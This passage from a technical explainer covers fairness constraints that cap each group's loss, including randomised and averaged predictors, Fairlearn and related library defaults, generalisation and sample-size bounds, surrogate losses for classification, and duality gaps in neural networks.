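Both algorithms return a mixture of models, and for some model classes only a mixture can meet the cap. Suppose the two-group example allows only the constants 0.3 and 0.7. The first gives group losses of 0.02 and 0.18, and the second gives 0.18 and 0.02. Neither meets a common cap of 0.10, but a randomised predictor that uses each half the time does, because its expected loss is 0.10 for both groups.

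This class has no model that meets both caps, so no choice of multipliers could make the weighted learner return one. As λ_B rises with λ_A at zero, the learner returns 0.3 until λ_B reaches 0.6, then jumps to 0.7. The rounds switch between two models that each exceed a cap, and only their average over time meets both caps. Randomisation smooths out such jumps because the group losses of a mixture are linear in its probabilities. That linearity also guarantees that the game has a saddle point for any model class.

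A randomised predictor is awkward to deploy, though, because two applicants with identical records can get different scores, and so can one applicant who applies twice. If the loss is convex, you can often avoid this by averaging the models' predictions instead of picking one model at random.

Let the mixture use model f_k with probability q_k. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so for every person

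ℓ(Y, Σ q_k f_k(X)) ≤ Σ q_k ℓ(Y, f_k(X)).

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction and the right side is the expected loss of the random draw. Taking the average over group a gives

group loss of the averaged predictor ≤ group loss of the mixture ≤ ζ_a,

provided the mixture meets the cap. The same argument applies to the overall loss. The averaged predictor is therefore at least as good as the mixture for every group and overall, and it involves no chance. Under squared error, the improvement for each person equals the variance of the models' predictions for that person.

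This works only if the average is an allowed model. For linear models it always is, because averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the coefficients. If the class contains only the constants 0.3 and 0.7, their average of 0.5 would give both groups a loss of 0.06, but it is not in the class. An average of several decision trees is a usable predictor, but it is no longer a single tree that someone can read. An average of 0s and 1s is generally neither 0 nor 1, so the argument does not apply to yes-or-no decisions.

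If a mixture breaks the cap because the algorithm stopped too soon, averaging its models can't fix it. In the run above, all the constants approach 0.45 from below, so group B's loss is above its cap for every model in the mixture. After ten rounds, group B's loss is 0.0954 under the even mixture and 0.0950 under the averaged constant, 0.426. The tenth model alone has a much lower loss, 0.0853. Since the multiplier is the sum of all past steps, the mixture's excess over the cap after T rounds is exactly the next λ_B divided by 2T. This excess falls to about 0.0014 after 100 rounds. The last model is the best one here because the problem is smooth and strongly convex, but in the example with two allowed constants, the last model always breaks a cap.

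### Software

The settings below come from the documentation for Fairlearn version 0.9. The library's latest release is version 0.14.0, of June 8, 2026, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A developer passes a training algorithm a constraint object and an ordinary model whose fitting routine accepts example weights. The constraint here is `BoundedGroupLoss(loss, upper_bound=None)`, where `upper_bound` is the cap shared by all groups.

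The loss can be squared or absolute error, and both require a minimum and maximum value. Fairlearn clips values outside that range before computing the loss, which can understate errors. With a range of 0 to 1, a prediction of 1.3 for a label of 0.9 counts as a prediction of 1, so its squared error is 0.01 instead of 0.16.

`ExponentiatedGradient` implements the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, with these defaults in Fairlearn's documentation:

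- `eps=0.01` sets the limit on the multipliers. In the source code, Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, B is 1/eps, or 100.
- `max_iter=50` is the maximum number of rounds.
- `nu=None` lets the library choose the tolerance from the statistical uncertainty in the data.
- `eta0=2.0` sets the initial learning rate, which the source code divides by B to get 0.02.
- `run_linprog_step=True` adds a linear program after each round that looks for the best mixture of the models found so far.

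Without the linear program, the exponentiated-gradient updates can be too slow to find the best model in 50 rounds. On the two-group example with a cap of 0.0825, B = 100 and a step size of 0.02, each update changes each score by less than 0.0005. After 50 rounds the multipliers would still be close to their starting values of about 33, and the constant would still be near 0.498. That model meets the cap, but its overall loss is 0.0596, compared with 0.0505 for the best constant that meets the cap. Training without the linear program will probably need more rounds or a smaller B.

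The fitted object stores its models in `predictors_` and their probabilities in `weights_`. Calling `predict` draws a model separately for each data point, so repeated calls can give different answers unless the user fixes the random seed. A developer can instead compute the averaged prediction from the stored models and probabilities. An older version of the source code keeps the mixture from the round with the smallest gap and has no equivalent of the null check, so its users have to check for themselves whether the mixture meets the caps.

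`GridSearch` fixes a grid of multipliers before training (10 by default, with values up to 2.0), trains one model for each, and predicts with a single model, so its output involves no randomness. By default it picks the model with the lowest equally weighted sum of error and "constraint violation".

For bounded group loss, this rule can select a model without using the cap. In an older version of *grid_search.py*, the violation term is the highest value that the constraint's `gamma` method returns, and for this constraint `gamma` returns the group losses without subtracting the cap. The rule then minimises half the overall loss plus half the worst group loss. In the two-group example, a fine enough grid would lead it to the constant 0.5 whether the cap was 0.0825 or 0.12. To get 0.45, the user would have to lower `constraint_weight` from 0.5 to about 0.22, a value that is hard to guess from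 the cap. That version also keeps the trained models, so it is safer to take the one with the lowest overall loss among those that meet the cap.

AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, wraps Fairlearn's grid search as `GridSearchReduction`. Its latest release is 0.6.1, from April 2024. The wrapper uses the same defaults for the grid and the constraint weight, and by default it drops the protected attribute from the features. Its documentation describes the result as the regressor with the lowest error subject to bounded group loss, but no parameter sets the cap directly. To set one, a user must build a Fairlearn constraint object and pass that in. Even then, the selection rule described above determines which model is returned.

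SAP, the business software company, includes the constraint in the Python client for its HANA database. *FairMLRegression* takes the cap as `fair_bound` and trains only gradient-boosted trees. By default it excludes the protected attribute from the features, limits the multipliers to 100, uses a learning rate of 0.02 and runs between 5 and 50 rounds. The limit, learning rate and maximum number of rounds match Fairlearn's, but the parameter list includes no linear-program step. If the update follows the published formula, training may start slowly, as in the two-group example, and raising the maximum number of rounds is a sensible first check.

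SAP also lets the user choose squared error for the objective and absolute error for the caps, or the reverse. The simple reweighting then no longer works, because the two sums in the Lagrangian contain different losses. The documentation describes an earlier release of the client. DepScope's package tracker entry, *hana-ml*, lists 2.28.26042901 as the latest version.

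## What the guarantee promises and how much data it needs

The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues learns from a sample of people and stops after a finite number of rounds. If it stops early, the model may exceed a cap even on the training examples. If the sample is small, a model that meets the cap in training may still exceed it on everyone else. Theorem 3 of *Fair Regression* bounds these two errors together. Both errors shrink to zero as the data grow, but at ordinary sample sizes the bound is too loose for a developer to learn much about a particular model. Testing the model on fresh data is far more informative.

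### The theorem

Let n be the number of training examples, n_a the number in group a, |A| the number of groups and δ (delta) the accepted probability of failure, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. The theorem also uses an exponent ω (omega), at most 1/2, for how fast sampling error falls with more data for the chosen model class. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, note that ω is 1/2 for the vast majority of model families, including linear models with bounded coefficients and neural networks. Sampling error then falls as 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

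The developer trains with a loosened cap, ζ_a + C′ n_a^−ω, where the constant C′ depends on the model class and the confidence level. The tolerance ν shrinks in proportion to n^−ω, and the limit B on the multipliers grows in proportion to n^ω. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of these statements is true:

- The algorithm returns a randomised predictor Q̂, and for every randomised predictor Q* that meets the real caps,
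  overall loss of Q̂ ≤ overall loss of Q* + Õ(n^−ω),
  loss of group a under Q̂ ≤ ζ_a + Õ(n_a^−ω) for every group a.
- The algorithm returns null, and no randomised predictor in the class meets the real caps.

The notation Õ(n^−ω) means a constant times n^−ω, ignoring logarithmic factors. The overall loss is close to the best the caps permit, with an error that depends on the size of the whole sample. Each group's loss may exceed its cap by an amount that depends on the size of that group's sample. In a dataset of 100,000 people, a group that makes up 1% has 1,000 examples, and its sampling error is about ten times that of the overall loss.

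A null result is strong evidence that no model meets the caps. A returned predictor is only weak evidence that some model does, because the algorithm uses looser caps in training and can return a predictor even when no model meets the real ones. In that case, the guarantee on overall loss doesn't apply, because there is no Q* to compare with. The guarantee on group losses still holds, because the algorithm's final check has confirmed that every group's training loss is close to its loosened cap.

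### The error from stopping early

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* supplies this half of the proof. It treats training as the game described earlier, between a model player and a multiplier player. The argument rests on regret, which is how much a player loses over T rounds compared with the best single choice in hindsight. With exponentiated-gradient updates and losses between 0 and 1, the multiplier player's average regret is at most

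B ln(|A| + 1) / (ηT) + ηB.

The model player answers each round's multipliers with the best available model, so no fixed model would have done better. A result of Freund and Schapire from 1996 then makes the players' average choices an approximate saddle point, with a gap no larger than the average regret. With the step size η = ν/(2B), the second term equals ν/2, and the first falls to ν/2 after

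T = 4B² ln(|A| + 1) / ν² rounds.

It remains to turn a small gap into a statement about the caps. Let Q be any predictor that meets the training caps. Its Lagrangian value is at most its overall loss, because the multipliers are non-negative and none of its excesses is positive. Since (Q̂, λ̄) is within ν of a saddle point, L(Q̂, λ̄) is at most ν above that value. It is also at most ν below the value that the worst possible multipliers would give, and those multipliers put all of B on the group furthest above its cap. Together,

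loss of Q̂ + B × (largest excess of Q̂, or 0 if there is none) ≤ loss of Q + 2ν.

Dropping the excess term shows that the overall training loss of Q̂ is within 2ν of the best. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, the loss of Q is at most 1 above that of Q̂, so the largest excess is at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

With B = 20, ν = 0.05 and two groups, the excess is at most 0.055 after about 703,000 rounds. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default. In the theorem, B and 1/ν grow in proportion to √n when ω is 1/2, so the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to n². Ten times as much data can therefore require a hundred times as many rounds.

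Both of these worst-case figures are pessimistic. The 1 in (1 + 2ν)/B allows for the gap between a predictor with no loss and one with the highest possible loss. In the original two-group example with a cap of 0.0825, the best constant prediction that meets the cap has an overall loss only 0.0049 above the unconstrained minimum. Replacing the 1 with 0.0049 lowers the bound on the excess from 0.055 to about 0.005.

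The algorithm also checks its gap every round and stops once the gap is small enough, which can happen long before the worst-case number of rounds. In a demonstration notebook for AIF360, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, the same algorithm finished after 29 calls to the weighted learner under a different fairness constraint. Fairlearn's extra linear program probably helps the algorithm stop sooner.

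For a developer, the measured gap matters more than the number of rounds. With Fairlearn's default B of 100, even the best step size guarantees only a gap of at most about 30 after 50 rounds, which would allow an excess of about 0.6. An older version of Fairlearn's source code stores the smallest gap it measured as `best_gap_`. Using that value as ν in (1 + 2ν)/B bounds the excess for the actual run, provided some predictor meets the training caps. The Fairlearn documentation gives a looser limit, 2 × (eps + best_gap).

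Diana and colleagues prove similar bounds for their two algorithms. Let ε be the accepted error, both in the overall loss and in each group's excess (for minimax, only the worst group loss matters). For two groups, the numbers of rounds that suffice are:

| Algorithm | Problem | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinimaxFair | minimax | 35 | 3,466 |
| Exponentiated gradient | caps | about 213,000 | about 1.8 billion |
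| MinimaxFairRelaxed | caps | 270,400 | about 250 billion |

The minimax problem needs much less computation because its group weights can always be rescaled to add up to 1. Enforcing a cap to within ε may require multipliers of about 1/ε, and a wider range takes longer to search. The bound grows as 1/ε⁴ for exponentiated gradient and as 1/ε⁶ for MinimaxFairRelaxed. Real runs can be much shorter than these bounds, as in the hand-worked example in the previous section.

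All these bounds assume that the weighted learner finds the true minimum each time, which is realistic for convex losses but generally not for neural networks.

### The error from a finite sample

A model's average loss on 1,000 people is usually close to its average loss in the population they come from. The estimate is less reliable when the model was trained on those same people, because training searches through many models and tends to pick one whose loss on them is low partly by luck. This effect can be larger when the model class is richer.

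Rademacher complexity measures that room. Attach a random sign σ_i to each of n points, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the model whose predictions correlate most strongly with the signs. The complexity is the average strength of that best correlation, for the least favourable choice of points:

R_n(F) = max over u₁, …, u_n of E[ max over f in F of |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(u_i)| ].

The formal definition uses suprema instead of the maxima. The signs are random noise, so a class that can match them well can also match the noise in real labels. For the class of constants between 0 and 1, the best choice is always c = 1, and R_n is about 0.8/√n. For linear models whose coefficient vectors have length at most W, on features of length at most V, R_n is at most WV/√n.

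With probability at least 1 − δ′, the training loss and the true loss then differ, for every model in the class at once, by at most

4R_n(F) + 2/√n + √(2 ln(2/δ′)/n).

The proof in *Fair Regression* starts from the largest gap between training loss and true loss across the whole class. Replacing one example changes this gap only slightly, so the gap is rarely far above its average, and the last term of the bound covers that variation. The average gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. The theorem requires a 1-Lipschitz loss, meaning one that never changes faster than the prediction, because the complexity of the losses is then at most 2R_n(F) + 1/√n. Doubling this gives the first two terms.

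Agarwal and colleagues apply the result once to the whole sample, with failure probability δ/2, and once to each group's examples, with failure probability δ/(2|A|). The margin for group a is therefore

m_a = 4R_{n_a}(F) + 2/√n_a + √(2 ln(4|A|/δ)/n_a).

The paper's appendix has ln(4/δ) in the group bound, but splitting the failure probability among the groups requires the factor |A|, which the theorem includes. For two groups and 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 0.164 with 1,000 examples in the group and 0.016 with 100,000. The complexity of the class adds to these totals.

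Diana and colleagues reach the same conclusion for yes-or-no classifiers, using the VC dimension d in place of Rademacher complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible pattern. Their margin is on the order of √((ln(1/δ) + d ln n_a)/n_a), and they note that the smallest group dominates the error in the worst group's loss. A bound on each group's error is enough for caps, because each cap concerns only one group's loss. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* explains that lexicographic fairness needs a longer argument because it also depends on how the groups' losses relate to each other.

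Experiments confirm that fairness on the training set may not carry over to new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, with gender as the protected attribute. Disparity was larger on test data than on training data, both with ordinary training and with three methods that add a fairness penalty, especially when data were scarce. Some of the penalties reduced this gap slightly, while others widened it, in certain cases doubling it. The study measured disparity by statistical parity, so the sizes of these gaps don't transfer to caps. Because parity compares two groups, the study's bound also depends on both groups' sample sizes, whereas the margin for a cap depends only on the sample size of the group it covers.

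### Why a model can exceed its stated cap

The theorem loosens each training cap by at least m_a. This ensures that a predictor which meets the real caps also meets the training caps, despite an unlucky sample, and so a null result can count as evidence that the real caps are infeasible. The price is that the margin counts twice. The training loss may be m_a above the real cap, and the true loss may be m_a above the training loss. With the optimisation error added, the guarantee is

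loss of group a ≤ ζ_a + 2m_a + (1 + 2ν)/B.

The next table applies this to the simplest useful class, constants between 0 and 1, with two groups, 95% confidence, B = 20 and ν = 0.05.

| Examples in the group | Margin m_a | Possible excess over the stated cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.265 | 0.585 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.223 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.072 |

The theorem requires halving the squared error, so the cap of 0.0825 in the two-group example becomes about 0.041. Even with a million examples per group, the error could exceed the cap by more than 0.041, mostly because B is only 20. With 1,000 examples, the bound is close to useless even for a model with a single parameter.

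A developer who wants the stated cap to hold can instead tighten the training cap to ζ_a − m_a − (1 + 2ν)/B. Any predictor the algorithm returns then meets the stated cap with high probability, but a null result no longer shows that the stated caps are infeasible. With 1,000 examples per group, the tightened cap in this example would be negative, which no model can meet. In Fairlearn, users have to build any margin into `upper_bound` themselves, whether they are loosening or tightening the cap.

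### Certifying a finished model on fresh data

The sampling margin is large because it covers every model that training might have chosen. After training, a developer needs a margin for only one model. If the test examples played no part in training, the model was chosen independently of them, so the margin computed from them doesn't depend on the complexity of the model class.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1 and m fresh examples from each group, with probability at least 1 − δ every group's true loss is at most

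test loss + √(ln(|A|/δ)/(2m)).

For two groups, 95% confidence and 1,000 fresh examples per group, the margin is 0.043. That is about a quarter of the 0.164 above, and it applies only once. The margin is the same whether the model is a constant or a large neural network, and it doesn't require a Lipschitz loss or an exact weighted learner. The same test works for a randomised predictor if the developer computes its expected loss on each example from the stored models and their probabilities.

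A test can certify a cap only if the model is comfortably below it. The solution to the capped problem usually isn't, because a cap that binds leaves the group exactly at the cap, and no realistic amount of test data can then show that the model complies. The developer has to train with a tighter cap. In the two-group example, the constant 0.5 gives both groups a loss of 0.06, and if the test losses also come out at 0.06, Hoeffding's inequality certifies the cap of 0.0825 with about 3,600 fresh examples per group. A sharper version of the inequality, which takes advantage of low losses, needs about 1,000. It requires

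m × [p ln(p/ζ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ζ))] ≥ ln(|A|/δ),

where p is the test loss and ζ is the cap. The extra room below the cap costs accuracy, because the overall loss rises from 0.0505 to 0.0600.

Reusing a test set weakens the test. If a developer tries 20 models on the same test set and keeps the best, the logarithm in the formula must account for all 20, and the margin for 1,000 examples per group rises from 0.043 to 0.058. Retraining in response to test results is worse, because the later models depend on the test data and the formula no longer applies. Testing also takes examples away from training, which is a problem for small groups. Passing the test shows that the model meets the caps, but doesn't show that its overall loss is the lowest possible.

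### How much data any method needs

The bounds so far apply to particular algorithms and a fixed dataset. Multi-distribution learning is a separate line of research on how much data any method would need to perform well on all k groups. The learner may choose how many examples to draw from each group and can change that choice as results come in. The usual target is a worst-group error within ε of the minimax value. A method that reaches this target also meets any common cap at least ε above the minimax value, but it isn't designed to keep the overall loss low.

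Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) review the results for yes-or-no classifiers in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*. If some classifier in the class makes no errors on any group, about (d + k)/ε examples are enough in total, where d is the VC dimension. With no assumption about the labels, the number needed is about (d + k)/ε², and work published in 2024 established that this many examples can produce a single classifier for all groups. Learning each group separately takes about dk/ε² examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten groups with d = 100 and ε = 0.05 need about 44,000 examples when learned together and 400,000 when learned separately.

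The learner needs less data when it reuses what the groups share. In one version of the method, it trains a classifier on an equal mixture of all the groups it has not yet served well, then tests it on each of them. If the average excess error across these groups is at most ε, at least half of them have an excess below 2ε. Those groups now have a good classifier and drop out, and the learner repeats the process with the rest. The number of training rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of k.

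This version gives different groups different classifiers. When all groups must share one predictor, the methods that need the least data are inherently randomised, and Hanashiro and colleagues cite a proof that converting these methods' output into a single fixed classifier is computationally hard. The randomisation in the previous section's predictors is therefore not specific to one algorithm.

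Their own result is less encouraging. They assume that one classifier is the best possible for every group and that labels contradict it with a probability bounded below one half. With a single group, this assumption cuts the data requirement from about d/ε² to about d/ε. One might expect (d + k)/ε for k groups, but they prove that any method needs at least on the order of

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

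examples when the noise is constant. For d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the hoped-for total is about 110,000 and the proven one about 1.1 million, again ignoring constants. The first term is the cost of learning. The second is the cost of checking, for every group, that the classifier really is near-optimal, and it falls below 1/ε² per group only if learning that group separately is cheaper. The bound applies even if the method may use a different classifier for each group, so a single shared model can't escape it.

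The data requirement grows by a further term of order k√d/ε if each group's error must be within ε of that group's own lowest achievable error and that lowest error is unknown. This matters to a developer who wants to set each group's cap according to how predictable the group is, because measuring predictability also takes data.

Most developers can't sample as freely as this research assumes. They may have a fixed dataset, or be able to commission new data only once or twice. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies how the amount of data needed depends on the number of rounds in which the learner may redirect its sampling. With a fixed dataset, the per-group margins above apply, and the smallest group limits the guarantee. If the budget allows for more data, the research still supports collecting it first for the groups whose losses are near or above their caps,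 while setting aside enough of it to test every group.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The caps limit each group's average loss, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any individual. A group loss of 0.08 in 0-1 error means that the model is wrong about 8% of the group, and it may be wrong about the same people every time.

The guarantee also does not cover subgroups that the developer did not list. Capping the error for women and for Black people, for example, does not cap it for Black women. Developers can add such intersections as groups of their own, but each has fewer examples. With 100,000 people in two equal groups, the sampling margin is 0.023 before accounting for model complexity. Splitting the same people into 40 equal groups by sex, race and age raises it to 0.120. Most of the increase comes from having 2,500 examples per group instead of 50,000. The number of groups itself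 adds little because it affects the margin only through a logarithm.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used. If only the groups' shares of that population later change, each group's loss stays the same, because it is an average within the group. If all groups have the same cap, the overall loss also stays below it. In the two-group example, the capped model, which always predicts 0.45, has an overall loss of 0.0505 when group B makes up 20% of the population and 0.0625 when it makes up half. The unconstrained model's loss rises from 0.0456 to 0.0744, so the capped model becomes the more accurate of the two.

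A change within a group has no such limit. If the average label in group B moves from 0.7 to 0.8, the constant prediction of 0.45 gives that group a loss of 0.1425, above the cap of 0.0825. The developer can detect this only by collecting new labelled examples from group B.

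## Classification and neural networks

The guarantees assume a learner that exactly minimizes weighted loss, which is generally unavailable for yes-or-no classifiers and neural networks. Large networks can also meet almost any cap on the training data and still exceed it on new people.

### Why classification error is hard to cap directly

The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues covers 0-1 error, provided the learner can minimise the weighted error rate exactly. This is easy for a very small class, such as cut-offs on one test score, because the learner can try every cut-off. Linear rules on fifty features can split the same people in too many ways to try them all. Gradient methods don't help, because a small change to a coefficient usually leaves everybody's predicted class the same, so the error rate stays flat until somebody crosses the boundary, and then it jumps. Diana and colleagues state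 that no efficient algorithm exists for this problem, and they call their own method a "principled heuristic" when it trains classifiers.

An inexact learner invalidates only part of the guarantee. The example weights in the Lagrangian add up to 1 plus the sum of the multipliers, so their total can be as high as 1 + B. Suppose B is 100 and the learner always gets within one percentage point of the lowest weighted error rate. The Lagrangian can then be off by 1.01, which is more than the whole range of the overall loss, so the theorem no longer limits how far the result is from the best. If the algorithm finds no model that meets the caps, one may still exist, because the learner may have missed it. The algorithm's final check still works because it measures each group's training error directly, and a test on fresh data works for the same reason.

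In practice, developers train on a surrogate loss, usually log loss, which is convex for logistic regression. They then have to choose which loss to use when updating the multipliers. If the learner and the multiplier updates both use log loss, the algorithm provably solves the problem with caps on log loss instead of 0-1 error. If the multiplier updates use 0-1 error, the caps apply to the intended quantity, but the proof fails because the learner and the updates no longer share one objective.

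Diana and colleagues updated the weights with log loss and reported 0-1 errors. They traced the trade-off between overall and worst-group loss on 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's phone marketing, grouped by customers' jobs. The curve had a similar shape under both losses, so log loss was a good stand-in for 0-1 loss on that dataset.

Other surrogates follow the error rate more closely. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) in constraints on the rate of positive predictions. Gradient descent can work with this curve, but the problem is no longer convex.

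Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, argue that training with surrogates or penalties never guarantees that the model meets the constraint. They add a final layer to the network that moves each batch of predictions to the nearest batch that satisfies a parity requirement. This works for statistical parity, which depends only on predictions and group membership. The layer cannot enforce a cap on loss, because loss also depends on labels, which are unknown at prediction time.

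### What a cap on log loss guarantees about errors

A classifier that picks the more probable class can be wrong only if the model gave the true class a probability of 1/2 or less. Every error therefore has a log loss of at least ln 2, about 0.693, and every correct prediction has a log loss of at least 0. Averaging over a group gives

error rate of group a ≤ log loss of group a / ln 2.

A cap of 0.30 on log loss thus guarantees only that the group's error rate is at most 43%. Reaching that worst case requires an unusual model that gives the true class a probability slightly below 1/2 for 43% of the group and is correct and almost certain about everyone else.

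The bound halves if the model is calibrated within the group, meaning, for example, that 80% of the members given a probability of 80% have the outcome. A calibrated prediction of 1/2 is wrong only half the time, but its average log loss is still 0.693.

| Cap on log loss | Highest possible error rate | Highest if calibrated within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 87% | 43% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 22% |
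| 0.10 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.035 | 5% | 2.5% |

Actual error rates are often lower still. If a calibrated model is equally confident about every member of a group and its log loss on that group is 0.30, it misclassifies about 9% of them. But a model that is calibrated over the whole population may not be calibrated within each group, so a developer would have to check calibration for each group separately.

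A low error rate doesn't guarantee a low log loss. Suppose a model is wrong about 4% of a group and gives the true class a probability of 0.0001 in each of those cases. Those errors alone contribute 0.37 to the group's log loss, so the model exceeds a cap of 0.30 despite being right 96% of the time. The cap therefore excludes a good classifier if only the decisions matter, though excluding it may be justified if someone will act on the stated probabilities.

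With C = 5, the rescaling that Agarwal and colleagues use divides log loss by about 10, so a cap of 0.30 in natural units becomes 0.03 on their scale. An excess of only 0.01 on that scale is 0.10 in natural units, enough to raise the guaranteed limit on the error rate by 14 percentage points.

The same reasoning applies to Fairlearn's built-in losses when the model predicts a probability. If the predicted class is wrong, the probability is off by at least 1/2, so the error rate is at most twice the absolute error and at most four times the squared error. All these bounds are loose, and the most direct remedy is to train with a surrogate loss and then measure each group's error rate on fresh data.

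### Caps on one kind of error

An error rate counts two kinds of mistake as equal. A false positive is a prediction of 1 for someone whose label is 0, and a false negative is the reverse. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending, where a false positive can contribute to someone's wrongful imprisonment. They therefore cap each group's false positive rate, the share of its true negatives that the model labels positive:

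P[f(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 0] ≤ γ for every group a.

Training changes very little. Each example in group a with label 0 gets the weight 1/n + λ_a / n_{a,0}, where n_{a,0} is the number of such examples. Examples with label 1 keep the weight 1/n. Swapping the labels caps false negatives.

A model that always predicts 0 makes no false positives, so any model class that includes it can meet a false-positive cap of zero. Minimising the worst group's false positive rate is therefore pointless on its own, and the capped problem is meaningful only because its objective includes overall error. On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues got an overall error of 44% with a cap of zero. A false-positive cap is also useless as a diagnostic, because it is always feasible.

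Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, cap both kinds of error at once. They developed the idea for training across separate institutions, but the definition applies anywhere. A model satisfies conditional bounded group loss if

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a, Y = y] ≤ ζ_y for every group a and every label y.

Under 0-1 error, ζ_0 caps the false positive rate and ζ_1 caps the false negative rate. (The paper's example prints h(x) = y here, but the error is h(x) ≠ y.) Always predicting 0 no longer works, since its false negative rate is 100%. Randomly predicting 1 with probability p, regardless of the features, gives a false positive rate of p and a false negative rate of 1 − p, so it breaks at least one cap whenever ζ_0 + ζ_1 is below 1.

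Conditional caps imply an ordinary cap, because a group's loss is the average of its losses on each label, weighted by how common the labels are in that group:

loss of group a = Σ P(Y = y | A = a) × E[ℓ | A = a, Y = y] ≤ Σ P(Y = y | A = a) × ζ_y.

With ζ_0 = 0.10 and ζ_1 = 0.30, a group in which 20% of labels are positive has a loss of at most 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. If half the labels are positive, the limit is 0.20. The same pair of conditional caps thus allows different total error rates for groups with different shares of positive labels.

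Capping a group's overall error rate does not cap its error rate among people with the same true outcome. If 5% of a group has a disease, a model that classifies everyone in the group as healthy has an error rate of only 5% but misses every person with the disease.

Hu and colleagues call their definition a relaxation of equalized odds, which requires true and false positive rates to be the same in every group. The term is loose, because a model can meet either requirement without meeting the other, as with ordinary caps and equal losses. Suppose the cap on false positive rates is 10%. A model with a rate of 40% in every group has equal rates but exceeds the cap. A model with rates of 2% and 9% in two groups meets the cap, but its rates are unequal.

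Hu and colleagues argue that equalized odds can be impossible to meet when the model class isn't rich enough. But any class that includes a constant classifier can meet it, because predicting 0 for everyone gives all groups the same true and false positive rates. A limited class may still lack a useful classifier that meets it. Like ordinary caps, conditional caps avoid levelling down and keep convex training problems convex.

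The main disadvantage of capping each group's false negative and false positive rates separately is the amount of data needed. If a group has 1,000 test examples and 5% are positive, the developer has only 50 examples for checking the false negative cap. For two groups and 95% confidence across all four caps, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.21 for those 50 positives, compared with 0.05 for the 950 negatives.

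### Neural networks and the duality gap

A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, even when the loss is convex in the predictions, so training with multipliers can fail to find the best single model. In one example, the available models are the two constant predictors from earlier and a third model, R. The first constant predictor has a loss of 0.02 for group A and 0.18 for group B, the second has the reverse, and R has a loss of 0.11 for both groups. Group A is still 80% of the population, and the common cap is 0.12.

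Only R meets the cap, so the best overall loss for a single model is 0.11. But the weighted learner never returns R, because an even mixture of the other two models has a loss of 0.10 for both groups, so at least one of them has a lower weighted loss than R under any non-negative weights. The multipliers settle at λ_A = 0 and λ_B = 0.6, where the minimum of the Lagrangian, called the dual value, is 0.088. Here the dual value equals the lowest overall loss that a randomised predictor can achieve under the cap. The duality gap is 0.11 − 0.088 = 0.022.

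Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give a similar counterexample for minimax training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. With two data points and a non-convex loss, the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

A randomised predictor avoids the gap, but few developers want to store and deploy dozens of networks. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, show that one network can come close if the class is rich enough. Their argument replaces the networks with a larger, convex class, such as all continuous functions. If the loss is convex in the prediction, averaging can again replace randomising, so the capped problem over the larger class has no gap. Now suppose that some network comes within ν of every function in that class. (This ν measures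 approximation and has nothing to do with the tolerance in the training algorithm.) The solution's overall loss then exceeds the best possible by at most

(1 + Σ λ_a) × M × ν,

plus sampling error. M limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and the multipliers are those for caps tightened by Mν.

With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that add up to 0.28, the extra loss is at most 0.013. If stricter caps raise the sum of the multipliers to 20, the limit rises to 0.21. This approximation error affects only the overall loss. Whether the groups stay within their caps depends on the amount of data. The result also requires that some network meet the caps with a little room to spare. Both ν and the multipliers are hard to determine for a real network, so the formula is more useful for showing which quantities affect the extra loss than for calculating it.

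*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to losses that are not convex in the prediction. Averaging no longer helps with these losses. Instead of drawing one of two models at random, a predictor can use one model in some regions of the feature space and the other elsewhere. If the features vary continuously, some choice of regions gives all groups the same losses as the random draw at once. The loss must still change gradually with the prediction, so the theorem covers sigmoid surrogates but not 0-1 error.

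These theorems guarantee only that at least one network minimising the Lagrangian at the best multipliers roughly meets the caps. There may be several minimisers, and training may return one that does not meet them. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) partly addresses this problem by assuming a strongly convex objective. The idealised problem then has a single minimiser, and a sufficiently rich network class should have solutions near it. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) extends the link between richer networks and smaller gaps to limits on the loss of individual examples.

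Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, close the gap by changing the objective. Their augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over a cap. With the multipliers at zero, it reduces to

overall loss + α × Σ max(loss of group a − ζ_a, 0)².

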